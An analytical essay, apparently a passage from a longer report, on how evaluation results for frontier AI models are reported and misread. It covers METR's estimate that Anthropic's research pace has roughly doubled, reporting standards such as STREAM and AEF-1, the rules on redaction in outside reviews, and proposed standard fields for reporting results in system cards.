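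The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. "Twice as fast" means that the score of Anthropic's best models rises by twice as many points a year. In an April analysis for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that its models had gained 15.5 points a year before Opus 4.5 and 28.8 afterwards, which is almost twice as fast.

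METR's report contains several figures that a hurried reader could easily confuse.

| METR's figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier growth |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates of the same ratio under other choices of data and method |
| 1.4 | The ratio when the analysis includes other developers' models |
| About 2 (1.3 or 3 would be no surprise) | METR's overall judgement, which also uses unpublished evidence |
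| About 80% | The share of the current acceleration that METR attributes to AI |

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 allows for chance but assumes a fixed method of analysis. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is wider because it shows how the estimate changes with the method. A sceptic who quotes 1.1 and an alarmed reader who quotes 2.9 are both citing METR's work accurately, but each is picking an extreme.

METR's overall judgement is harder to check than the AECI ratio because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The judgement also applies only to well-specified tasks with clear answers, like those in benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) cautions that it is unclear how well the finding applies to messier real work.

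### When the earlier period ends

Any estimate of a speedup requires choosing a date when the pace changed, and that choice can greatly affect the result. In Anthropic's April analysis, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the change was dated to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and by a factor of 4.28 if it was dated to the release of Opus 4.6 the following February.

The earlier pace hardly changed between the two versions, from 15.5 points a year to 15.7. The later pace jumped from 28.8 to 67.4 because Mythos Preview, a very strong model, came only two months after Opus 4.6 and made a short line steep. METR had about a year of results after its break in October 2025, so a single model had much less influence on its estimate.

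The estimate also depends on the choice of earlier period. If AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in the summer of 2025, then METR's earlier period includes some progress due to AI, and the true speedup is larger than METR's estimate. But the policy uses the fastest sustained rate for comparison, not the average. If the score rose by, say, 18 points in the best year of the earlier period, instead of 15.5, the later rate of 28.8 would be only 1.6 times as fast.

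Press coverage blurred these dates. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". METR had compared the pace since October 2025 with the average pace over the previous 19 months. On the straight line METR fitted to the AECI scores, the faster pace had already begun a year before the story appeared. A reader could think that the pace rose steadily over the past twelve months and will probably keep rising, but the AECI estimate describes one change of pace. The opening sentence also leaves out the range and the limit to well-specified tasks.

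### Which models count

Including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimate of how much AI has sped up AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces this estimate through three documents. It was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report. It was about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model and 1.9 in METR's report. The first figure is only a lower limit, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise from 1.7 to 1.9 to newly included internal models, so the three figures do not establish that research sped up sharply within weeks.

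Mowshowitz also concedes that a sceptic looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that explanation.

Including unreleased models is right if the question is how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Public releases depend on safety decisions and commercial timing, and the trend in public models will fall further behind the company's actual progress now that it has paused general release of its most advanced ones. But outsiders can't test the models that raise the estimate.

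In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways, with only public models, only Opus models, or no trend lines. In dprkay's view, the data fit a substantial jump by Anthropic with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, which is well short of double. METR, however, had argued against a jump with no change of pace. The difference matters for forecasts because after a single jump, future models would improve at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas a lasting speedup would move them further above the old trend over time.

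The estimate falls furthest, to 1.4, when METR includes other companies' models. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the public version of the index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025, but progress in the industry's best models did not speed up twice. So nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic sped up simply because it adopted the same training method a year later.

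If that is right, an analysis of Anthropic alone compares its pace before and after the new method, while an analysis of all developers already includes OpenAI's faster progress in the earlier period. That would explain at least some of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. It would also mean that Anthropic's models really are improving about twice as fast as they used to, but not mainly because of AI.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

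METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. According to Lorica, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. This doesn't answer nostalgebraist's objection, because a company can switch to a better training method without its training compute growing any faster.

METR partly agrees with the sceptics about what started the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI explains most of why progress is still fast. Perhaps a new training method started the acceleration, and AI help has sustained it since the easy gains ran out. The published AECI scores can't confirm this, because different causes could produce the same trend. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing the pace to AI are redacted.

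EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) handled this better than most. Its headline refers only to benchmark progress at one company since a specific date. In the line below it, EconoTimes reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the gain but cited no decisive evidence.

The 80% estimate can also affect whether someone concludes that Anthropic has reached the threshold. If the pace of progress has doubled, and AI caused 80% of that 100% increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its old level. Anthropic would then have reached the threshold if it means "the pace has doubled, plausibly because of AI", but not if it means "AI has doubled the pace". For AI's share alone to amount to a doubling, the total pace would have to be 2.25 times its old level.

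Cotra's summary of the policy supports the second interpretation. Under that interpretation, nostalgebraist could be right to doubt the cause without showing that Anthropic is below its threshold. A sceptic would have to show either that AI is not even a plausible explanation or that the overall pace is clearly less than double. The estimate of 1.4 supports the sceptic's case better than the uncertainty about causes does.

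### How a twelvefold speedup fits a twofold pace

According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive, yet the models are improving only twice as fast. Cotra explains the gap by saying that progress depends on other things besides researchers' work.

1. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and AI hasn't made the supply grow faster. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally, so that the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Twelve times as much labour then makes discovery about 3.5 times as fast.
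2. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, and this continues at the old rate. If better methods used to account for two-thirds of progress, the overall pace becomes ⅔ × 3.5 + ⅓, or about 2.6 times the old one. If they accounted for half, it becomes about 2.2.
3. Researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. When they work faster they use these up sooner, and each new one takes more work. This pulls the overall pace down further, perhaps to about two.

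Calculating backwards from a doubling of overall progress, Cotra estimates that staff would need to work about ten times as fast, but stresses that the figure could be much higher or lower.

The two numbers can both be true, but neither confirms the other. If labour counted for a third in the first step, a twelvefold speedup would make the overall pace about 1.9 times the old one, before any allowance for harder discoveries. If labour counted for two-thirds, the pace would be about 3.8 times the old one. Almost any staff estimate between five and twenty could fit a doubling with suitable assumptions.

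It is also unclear what people mean when they report "12 times". Cotra's calculation requires researchers to do everything faster, as if they lived through 12 days for every day that passed outside. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt applies a similar definition to Anthropic's report of a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos. He asks whether Anthropic would be just as happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, and thinks it very unlikely that the gain was that large. Someone who now produces four times as many charts might sincerely report being four times as productive without meeting this definition.

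Counting code avoids relying on self-assessment, but it can overstate productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, agreed that eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research, but argued that, under standard economic models, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

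A journalist writing about Anthropic in 2026 could therefore choose between four speedups: 12-fold in people's impressions of their own work, 8-fold in lines of code, 4-fold in reported productivity with one model, and 2-fold in the improvement of the models themselves. The doubling condition uses only the last. A headline that AI makes Anthropic's research "12 times faster" would misstate what the 12 measures.

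### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

Anthropic has given different audiences different answers about whether it has met the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the filing for its share sale, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It also told investors that it had met the threshold, a day after judging that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it by itself.

Under the policy's wording, a company that expects a doubling has met the condition even if it hasn't observed one, so "we expect to get there" and "we are there" contradict each other less than they seem to. Readers could follow this more easily if Anthropic reported separately what it had observed and what it expected, with a date for each.

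Cotra concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. The best estimate is that AI research has sped up by a factor of about two, and AI is probably the main cause, which is enough under the policy as Cotra describes it. Cotra called the report the most important update on AI risk in a couple of years, mainly because faster research could produce better models, which would speed up research again. Cotra warns that if this compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

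Mowshowitz accepted the same estimate but was much less surprised, because he had already assumed that progress was accelerating. The report changed his mind only slightly, and he thought that people who changed their minds a lot had been wrong before. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. Readers who judge a finding's importance by how much it shocks experts would get opposite impressions from Cotra and Mowshowitz, even though the two agree on nearly everything in the report.

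They differ more from the sceptics in how they treat evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz thinks that the AECI figures are only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and that METR is hinting at a stronger one. This view has some merit, since METR based its conclusions largely on redacted material. But METR also wrote that much of that material "had multiple plausible interpretations" and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. The hidden evidence is therefore a reason to take METR's judgement seriously, but not to be more confident than METR is.

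A reader can also accept that the pace has doubled but doubt the forecast. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research completely, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence. The pace of progress doubled without faster growth in computing power, which counts against economists who thought a shortage of computing power would cancel out any gain in labour. That shortage could still slow progress later.

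Davidson's argument also gives sceptics less reason to be reassured by nostalgebraist. If AI did not cause the faster progress, something else made models easier to improve than people had thought, and future AI researchers would benefit from that too.

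## What reporting standards ask for, and what is withheld

Some details are missing from companies' reports because nobody thought to include them, and a checklist can help with those. Companies withhold others on purpose because publishing them could help an attacker or a competitor. Readers then have to decide how far to trust someone who has seen what was withheld.

### STREAM's 28 criteria

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Seven of its eight authors came from METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford University, and the eighth worked independently. They consulted 23 outside experts, including some at AI companies. They based the checklist partly on practice in medicine, where the CONSORT guidelines list what a clinical trial report should contain.

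The 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Group | One of its questions |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What score would show that the model has, or lacks, the dangerous ability? |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | How many questions did the model answer? |
| Model elicitation | Exactly which version of the model took the test? |
| Model performance | How uncertain is the score, and how many runs is it based on? |
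| Baseline performance | Who were the people in the comparison, and how did testers recruit them? |
| Results interpretation | What results would have led to a different conclusion? |

The last group also covers how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about them. A company that published these disagreements would show readers which of its conclusions were close calls.

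Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and most require further details for a full point. For example, a company meets the minimum on test size by giving the number of questions the model answered. If it used only part of a longer test, it must also give the length of the whole test and explain how it chose the questions.

The information has to be in the model report itself. A company gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the paper that introduced the test. This matters because few readers of a long system card will look up a second document for every score.

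### One criterion in use

The criterion most relevant to conflicting readings covers what a score can show. To meet the minimum, a company must state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability. For full credit, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test.

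McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company that gives its model multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting. The baseline for science undergraduates is 60%. The company registered in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because answering the questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has that ability, and would require further testing. The company also warns that about 30% of the questions focus on techniques that most attackers would probably not use.

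If the model scores 70%, a journalist who has read this can't reasonably report that the company found it dangerous. The company can't easily present 70% as reassuring either, because it has already committed to more tests.

The example leaves it unclear whether the 60% line applies to the score or to its whole confidence interval. On a test of 48 questions, a score of 55% has a 95% interval of about 41% to 69%, so the model's true ability could be on either side of the line. For the whole interval to be below 60%, the model would have to score about 45% or less. STREAM has a separate criterion on uncertainty, so a reader of a fully compliant report could at least spot the problem.

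STREAM covers only the quality of reporting. A company could meet every criterion with a badly designed test, as long as its report gave readers enough information to see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

The first version also covers only automated tests in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity or AI research would be fairly easy, but they offer only preliminary guidance on trials with people. This is a serious limitation for a 2026 system card. Anthropic's verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 rests mainly on experts' experience with the model, so Anthropic could get full marks for how it reports its question sets without explaining the evidence that mattered most.

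### Three reports from the spring of 2025

In October 2025, three of the people who wrote STREAM published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which scored the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the three scored the report independently, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the scores.

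| | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria at least partly met for a single test | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 | At most 5 of 19 |
| Human scores for the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Labelled confidence intervals for the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
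| Results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

For each of 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one company's report met the criterion partly or fully. Companies could therefore improve their reports a great deal by copying one another's practices. For example, Google DeepMind could have included human scores, as its competitors did, and they could have included confidence intervals, as Google DeepMind did.

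The omissions made it hard to tell what the scores meant. When the researchers added published expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

The version of the test also mattered for o3. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on the VCT, which suggests that o3 was no better at virology. But OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When SecureBio ran the test with its recommended method, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. SecureBio published its recommendation after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could not have followed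 it, but OpenAI could have warned that the format might hide an improvement.

Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how several results together would have changed its conclusion. It also reported on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the model had recalled facts or reasoned through a plan. Showing one question with the dangerous words blacked out would have helped, and OpenAI had published questions in that form in 2024.

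The researchers compared three reports, chosen because they were among the most detailed available at the time. Some other companies had published no report on their main models, or too little to score. The researchers thought reporting was becoming more detailed, so a critic should not use the 2025 scores to judge a 2026 card.

Later cards show progress on some criteria. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card uses headings to separate tests that bear on a threshold from those that are only informational, as STREAM asks. In its Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic gives the number of runs for some tests but doesn't say what evidence would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold.

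Counting the criteria a report meets can mislead. A report loses one point for leaving out an example question and the same for leaving out what would have changed its conclusion, although the second is usually far more important to someone deciding whether to believe a rule-out claim. A company that wanted a better score could fill in the easy items first.

### Flagging gaps without grading them

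*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects published results from many sources and flags what is missing. The software shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It does not use scores to rank companies, and it gives no letter grades or pass marks.

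The software lets readers choose between two views of the same record. A researcher sees a list of missing settings, while a policymaker sees a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The software uses existing records, so companies don't have to fill in another form.

By June 2026, the collection held more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. For 98.2% of the model and test pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Of 181 groups of results from more than one organisation, 94 showed differences above the software's 5% threshold.

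These figures cover AI tests in general, most of which are not for catastrophic risk. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a test of 100 questions. Still, the lack of second measurements matters, because a reader who has only the developer's score can't tell how much it depends on the developer's choices.

Flags are harder to game than grades, and they produce no total for headline writers to quote. But a reader who sees ten flags has to work out which ones matter. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) helps more with this because it explains why a reader needs each detail.

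*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier proposal with a confusingly similar name, sets out a short summary of a model's results, with spaces for the languages tested, the prompting method and any outside risk assessments. Its example for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, has "N.A." in every space for safety tests. Unlike the other two proposals, it also asks developers to provide a form for challenging a claim, name the team that will respond, and publish deadlines for that team's decisions. A critic who thinks that a company misread its own biology trial would then get an answer, and the company would have to correct the report if the critic was right.

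### Advice from governments, and duties in law

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, has published advice through its members. Canada's industry department, ISED, contributed *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which recommends openness by default, with more detail for systems that pose greater risks. It also recommends that evaluators explain a test's purpose and method, the model's settings and the limits of the results, and disclose their relationship with the developer.

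ISED advises withholding dangerous questions and answers, as well as successful methods of getting around safeguards, because both could help an attacker. It also advises withholding ordinary test questions that could end up in a future model's training data, because a model that has seen the answers will get a misleadingly high score. In each case, evaluators can still describe how they built and checked the test.

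California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53) requires less detail than any of these proposals. Its most extensive requirements apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. When such a company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and information whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted information for five years.

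The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model that could pose a systemic risk. The company also publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce such risks. The summary describes the results and safeguards at a high level, and the company can leave out whatever would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

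A company could probably satisfy both texts with a summary that scored poorly on STREAM, since neither requires it to publish the number of questions or the conditions under which experts took a test. The European arrangement at least gives a regulator the details. California's rule on redactions is more useful to ordinary readers, because knowing what kind of evidence is missing lets them judge how much it might matter.

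### Three tiers of disclosure

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members develop advanced AI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sorting information from biology tests into three tiers, based on who should see it.

| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, the participants' background, the main findings, the study's limitations |
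| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and vetted researchers | Full descriptions of the threat, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of the results |
| 3 | Those responsible for safeguarding against the risk | Specific weaknesses in a model, training data, private test sets |

Most of the reasons for withholding details concern hazards. A published detail might help someone make a weapon (an information hazard) or alert people to a form of misuse they had not considered (an attention hazard). For training data and private test sets, the Forum adds that companies want to protect their property.

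The Forum's tiers conflict with STREAM over interpretation. STREAM asks companies to publish how their results led to their conclusions, while the Forum would share a detailed "risk interpretation of evaluation results" only within trusted networks. A company that followed the Forum's advice could publish its scores and its verdict but keep most of the reasoning between them private, a combination that has let readers draw opposite conclusions.

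Some of this reasoning may be dangerous to publish, for instance if it identifies the step at which an attacker is most likely to fail. But much of it is safe. For example, an attacker would learn nothing useful from the statement "We would have changed our verdict if most of our experts had rated the model level with a leading specialist."

The Forum's experts disagreed about whether companies should publish their elicitation methods, meaning how they had enhanced a model for testing. Many wanted them to, but others feared that this would teach attackers to do the same. The Forum suggests that companies might publish a rougher description, such as the number of hours they spent. Readers could not repeat the test from that description, but they could tell a brief attempt from a serious one.

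How much a company should withhold also depends on the result. Some experts told the Forum that companies should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Details about a model that can't help with weapons reveal little that is dangerous, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, a company might publish little more than the overall level of risk.

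This makes sense for any single report, but it could distort the public record. If companies publish full details of reassuring tests and only brief summaries of worrying ones, outsiders will have the most evidence about the least dangerous models. Precautionary classification makes the rule even harder to apply, because a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous also can't tell how much it can safely publish. It could avoid this problem by deciding what to disclose before it sees the score.

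STREAM lets a company omit hazardous details and still get credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes that body's statement about them. Readers then know that someone outside the company has checked the details.

### What METR could and could not publish

METR's work in 2026 shows how such arrangements turn out in practice, because the terms changed from one project to the next.

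Anthropic's February risk report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company had not published. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work. METR reviewed the report's conclusions but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could tell readers that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

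In October, METR's staff reviewed another part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that gave the company much more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but did not change their conclusions.

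For the November assessment of AI research, Anthropic could redact only information that was not already public. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its companion review of the August risk report, it also described every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Yet in this project, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

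The terms of an agreement are a poor guide to how much a reader is missing, because an evaluator who sees more confidential material will have more to leave out. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team spent weeks with internal data and staff. A veto causes a different problem, because the public might never hear of a review that a company blocked. The reviews that do appear could then give too favourable a picture, even if none of them had been altered.

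Anthropic said the November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Someone worried about a race between AI companies could welcome this, since publishing a faster training method would speed up competitors too. A sceptic could reply that a company protecting its commercial lead would say the same thing. Both motives could be real, and either would justify removing much the same material. METR regretted that readers had to rely on its judgment.

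According to Brinsa, METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence. Anthropic could also decline individual requests. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models but, Brinsa reports, neither requested nor received access to try them itself. It could therefore more easily check what Anthropic's records implied than whether the recorded scores were right.

METR was free to question Anthropic's verdict on its own warning threshold, so the redactions did not hide an unwelcome conclusion. But anyone who disagreed with METR had little basis for challenging its conclusion, because the public could examine the benchmark trend and almost none of the evidence that METR considered more informative.

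### Standards for outside evaluators

Readers who have to trust an evaluator need to know who paid for the work and who could change the text. The AI Evaluator Forum has written a standard for this, AEF-1. SecureBio, a member of the forum, helped develop the standard and has described how it applies each part.

- **Access:** SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the company will release, and for another without safeguards. If its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.
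- **Money:** It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of testing, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. It discloses whether it was paid.
- **Control:** It chooses its own methods and writes its own public reports. Companies see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information.
- **Redaction:** Companies have no authority to remove results to hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. SecureBio says whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

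SecureBio also follows rules of its own, keeping part of each test entirely private and comparing models' scores on the private and shared parts. A much higher score on the shared part could mean that a model had seen the questions. SecureBio also publishes separate reports where it can, so that companies can't quote its findings out of context, and corrects those reports if it finds errors or changes its mind.

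METR, by contrast, is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it free access to their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Refusing payment removes one obvious pressure, but an unpaid evaluator can still depend on a company's goodwill, because a company that dislikes a review could offer less access next time.

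A standard like AEF-1 makes these pressures visible but can't remove them. Evaluators helped to write it, and SecureBio reported on its own compliance. The redaction rule can also be hard to apply. A company might consider a training metric confidential business information, while an evaluator might consider it the best evidence for an unfavourable finding. Both could be right, in which case the evaluator can only tell readers that something important is missing.

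### What a reviewer can stand in for

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) presents outside assessments as a way to confirm a company's claims, add independence and supply expertise. Outside assessment works well for factual claims. If a company can't publish the questions in a weapons test, an outsider can confirm, for example, that there were 200 questions, that the model did not refuse, and that three virologists checked the answers. Any competent reviewer would report the same facts, so readers lose little by not seeing the questions.

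It works less well for judgments. In November, METR had to weigh evidence that its own researchers and Anthropic's found hard to interpret. Brinsa reports that "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that even people with the same access did not all agree. Another team might have estimated a factor of 1.5 from the same material.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature. Companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra's post is about that risk, but biology has much the same problem, because nobody has agreed on what an expert-level score means for weapons. Cotra's argument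 weighs against relying too much on organisations like METR, Cotra's own employer.

Financial auditors can work in private because accountants largely agree on how to count revenue, but researchers are still working out how to measure uplift or a speedup in research, and they learn by criticising one another's methods in public. For example, nostalgebraist could argue that a new training method might explain Anthropic's faster progress only because the benchmark trend was public, and outsiders could not make a similar objection to the redacted evidence.

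A company that can't publish such evidence could still reduce its dependence on one reviewer by giving the same files to a second team and having both write down their estimates before comparing them. Estimates of 1.9 and 2.1 would give readers good reason to think that the evidence pointed to a doubling, while estimates of 1.3 and 2.1 would show that much of the answer depended on who was judging.

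It could also set a date for publishing what it withholds. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers might share a specific weakness in a model more widely after a fixed period, such as 12 months. Trade secrets about training also lose value as competitors catch up. A delayed release would come too late to affect the decision about that model, but outsiders could check whether the reviewer's judgment was sound and better decide how far to trust it next time.

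## Writing a result so that it has one reading

Most of the information readers need to interpret a test result is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. A company could publish it by giving every important test a standard entry in the system card, with ten fields in a fixed order. The table lists each field, the misreading it prevents, and the easiest way to fill it in without telling readers anything useful.

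| Field | Misreading it prevents | Cheapest empty answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The claim the test bears on | A result about one skill becomes a verdict on a whole threshold | "Relevant to biological risk" |
| 2. The decision rule, written before testing | The company appears to have fitted the line to the score | "We consider all the evidence together" |
| 3. The comparisons | Readers pick whichever baseline suits them | The company's previous model and nothing else |
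| 4. The effect and its interval | Chance becomes a finding, or a small trial becomes proof of safety | An interval that covers only repeated runs of the same questions |
| 5. The elicitation record | A weak attempt passes for a weak model | "We used state-of-the-art methods" |
| 6. The distance from the real task | A written test passes for laboratory work | "No test is perfect" |
| 7. The conclusion: shown, ruled out or undecided | "No evidence of danger" becomes "evidence of no danger" | "Undecided", every time |
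| 8. What result would have changed it | Readers can't tell a close call from a clear one | A result that no model could produce |
| 9. Who decided, and who disagreed | A disputed judgement passes for a unanimous one | "Our experts" |
| 10. When the conclusion expires | An old result passes for a description of current models | "We will update this as needed" |

The Mythos 5.1 card shows why the claim comes first. In the executive summary, Anthropic writes that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with" its own assessment of AI research. In a footnote 38 pages later, METR says its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Both statements are accurate, but a reader of the summary could easily think METR had checked the verdict on the threshold.

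### Three words for a conclusion

"Shown" should mean that a model without the ability would have been very unlikely to produce the result, and "ruled out" that a model with the ability would have been very unlikely to produce it. Any other result is "undecided". If the claim has a numerical threshold, a company can write "shown" when the whole uncertainty interval is above the threshold, "ruled out" when it is all below, and "undecided" when it includes the threshold.

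Many tests can't support all three conclusions. A poor result on the RNA task, for example, could help rule out CB-2, but a good one leaves it undecided. The decision rule should state which conclusions each range of scores can support, and how much elicitation is needed before a low score counts as evidence.

Anthropic has written something close to such a rule for AI research. In its CoBench test, a model gets a past snapshot of the company's code, logs and messages and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much higher. The unreleased Model 2 scored 62.8%, according to Mowshowitz. For anyone who accepts the 85% threshold, that score is evidence that Model 2 could not replace the staff, but a future score of 90% would not be enough to show that a model could.

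The report should put the company's response on a separate line from its conclusion, as in "Undecided. Action: we treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold." Journalists could still leave out "Undecided", but they would have to drop a whole sentence to do it.

### What medicine and climate science found

Medical researchers have tried two of these ideas for decades, writing down the analysis in advance and filling in a checklist.

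*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published after researchers had to register that outcome publicly in advance. Registration probably explains some of this fall, because researchers could no longer search their data for an outcome that had worked. But the study compared two periods and was not an experiment, so other changes in medicine may have contributed.

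Registration does little if nobody checks whether researchers followed the registered plan. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with the researchers' original plans (*COMPare*, 2019). Only nine trials reported their outcomes properly. On average, researchers added about five new outcomes per trial without saying so. The team sent the journals 58 letters of correction, and the journals published 23. An AI company that first publishes its decision rule alongside the score is asking for even more trust than these researchers were. It should give the rule to an outside evaluator before testing, and the evaluator should state in the card whether the company followed it.

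All five journals endorsed the CONSORT checklist. Lucy Turner, Shamseer and colleagues reviewed studies of its effect for the Cochrane Library in 2012 and found that journals that endorsed it had more complete reports on 25 of 27 measures, though only five of those differences were statistically significant. So the checklist probably made reports modestly more complete.

Complete reports can still mislead through spin, which in this research means wording that makes a result look better than it was. Boutron, Dutton and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting and Interpretation of Randomized Controlled Trials With Statistically Nonsignificant Results for Primary Outcomes*, found spin in the conclusions of 58% of the abstracts they read. In a later experiment, Boutron's team gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either with spin or rewritten without it. Clinicians who read the spun versions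 rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. Clinicians read trials as part of their work, so journalists on a deadline are unlikely to do better. This is the main reason to standardize the wording of the conclusion as well as the list of details, and to use the same wording in the executive summary.

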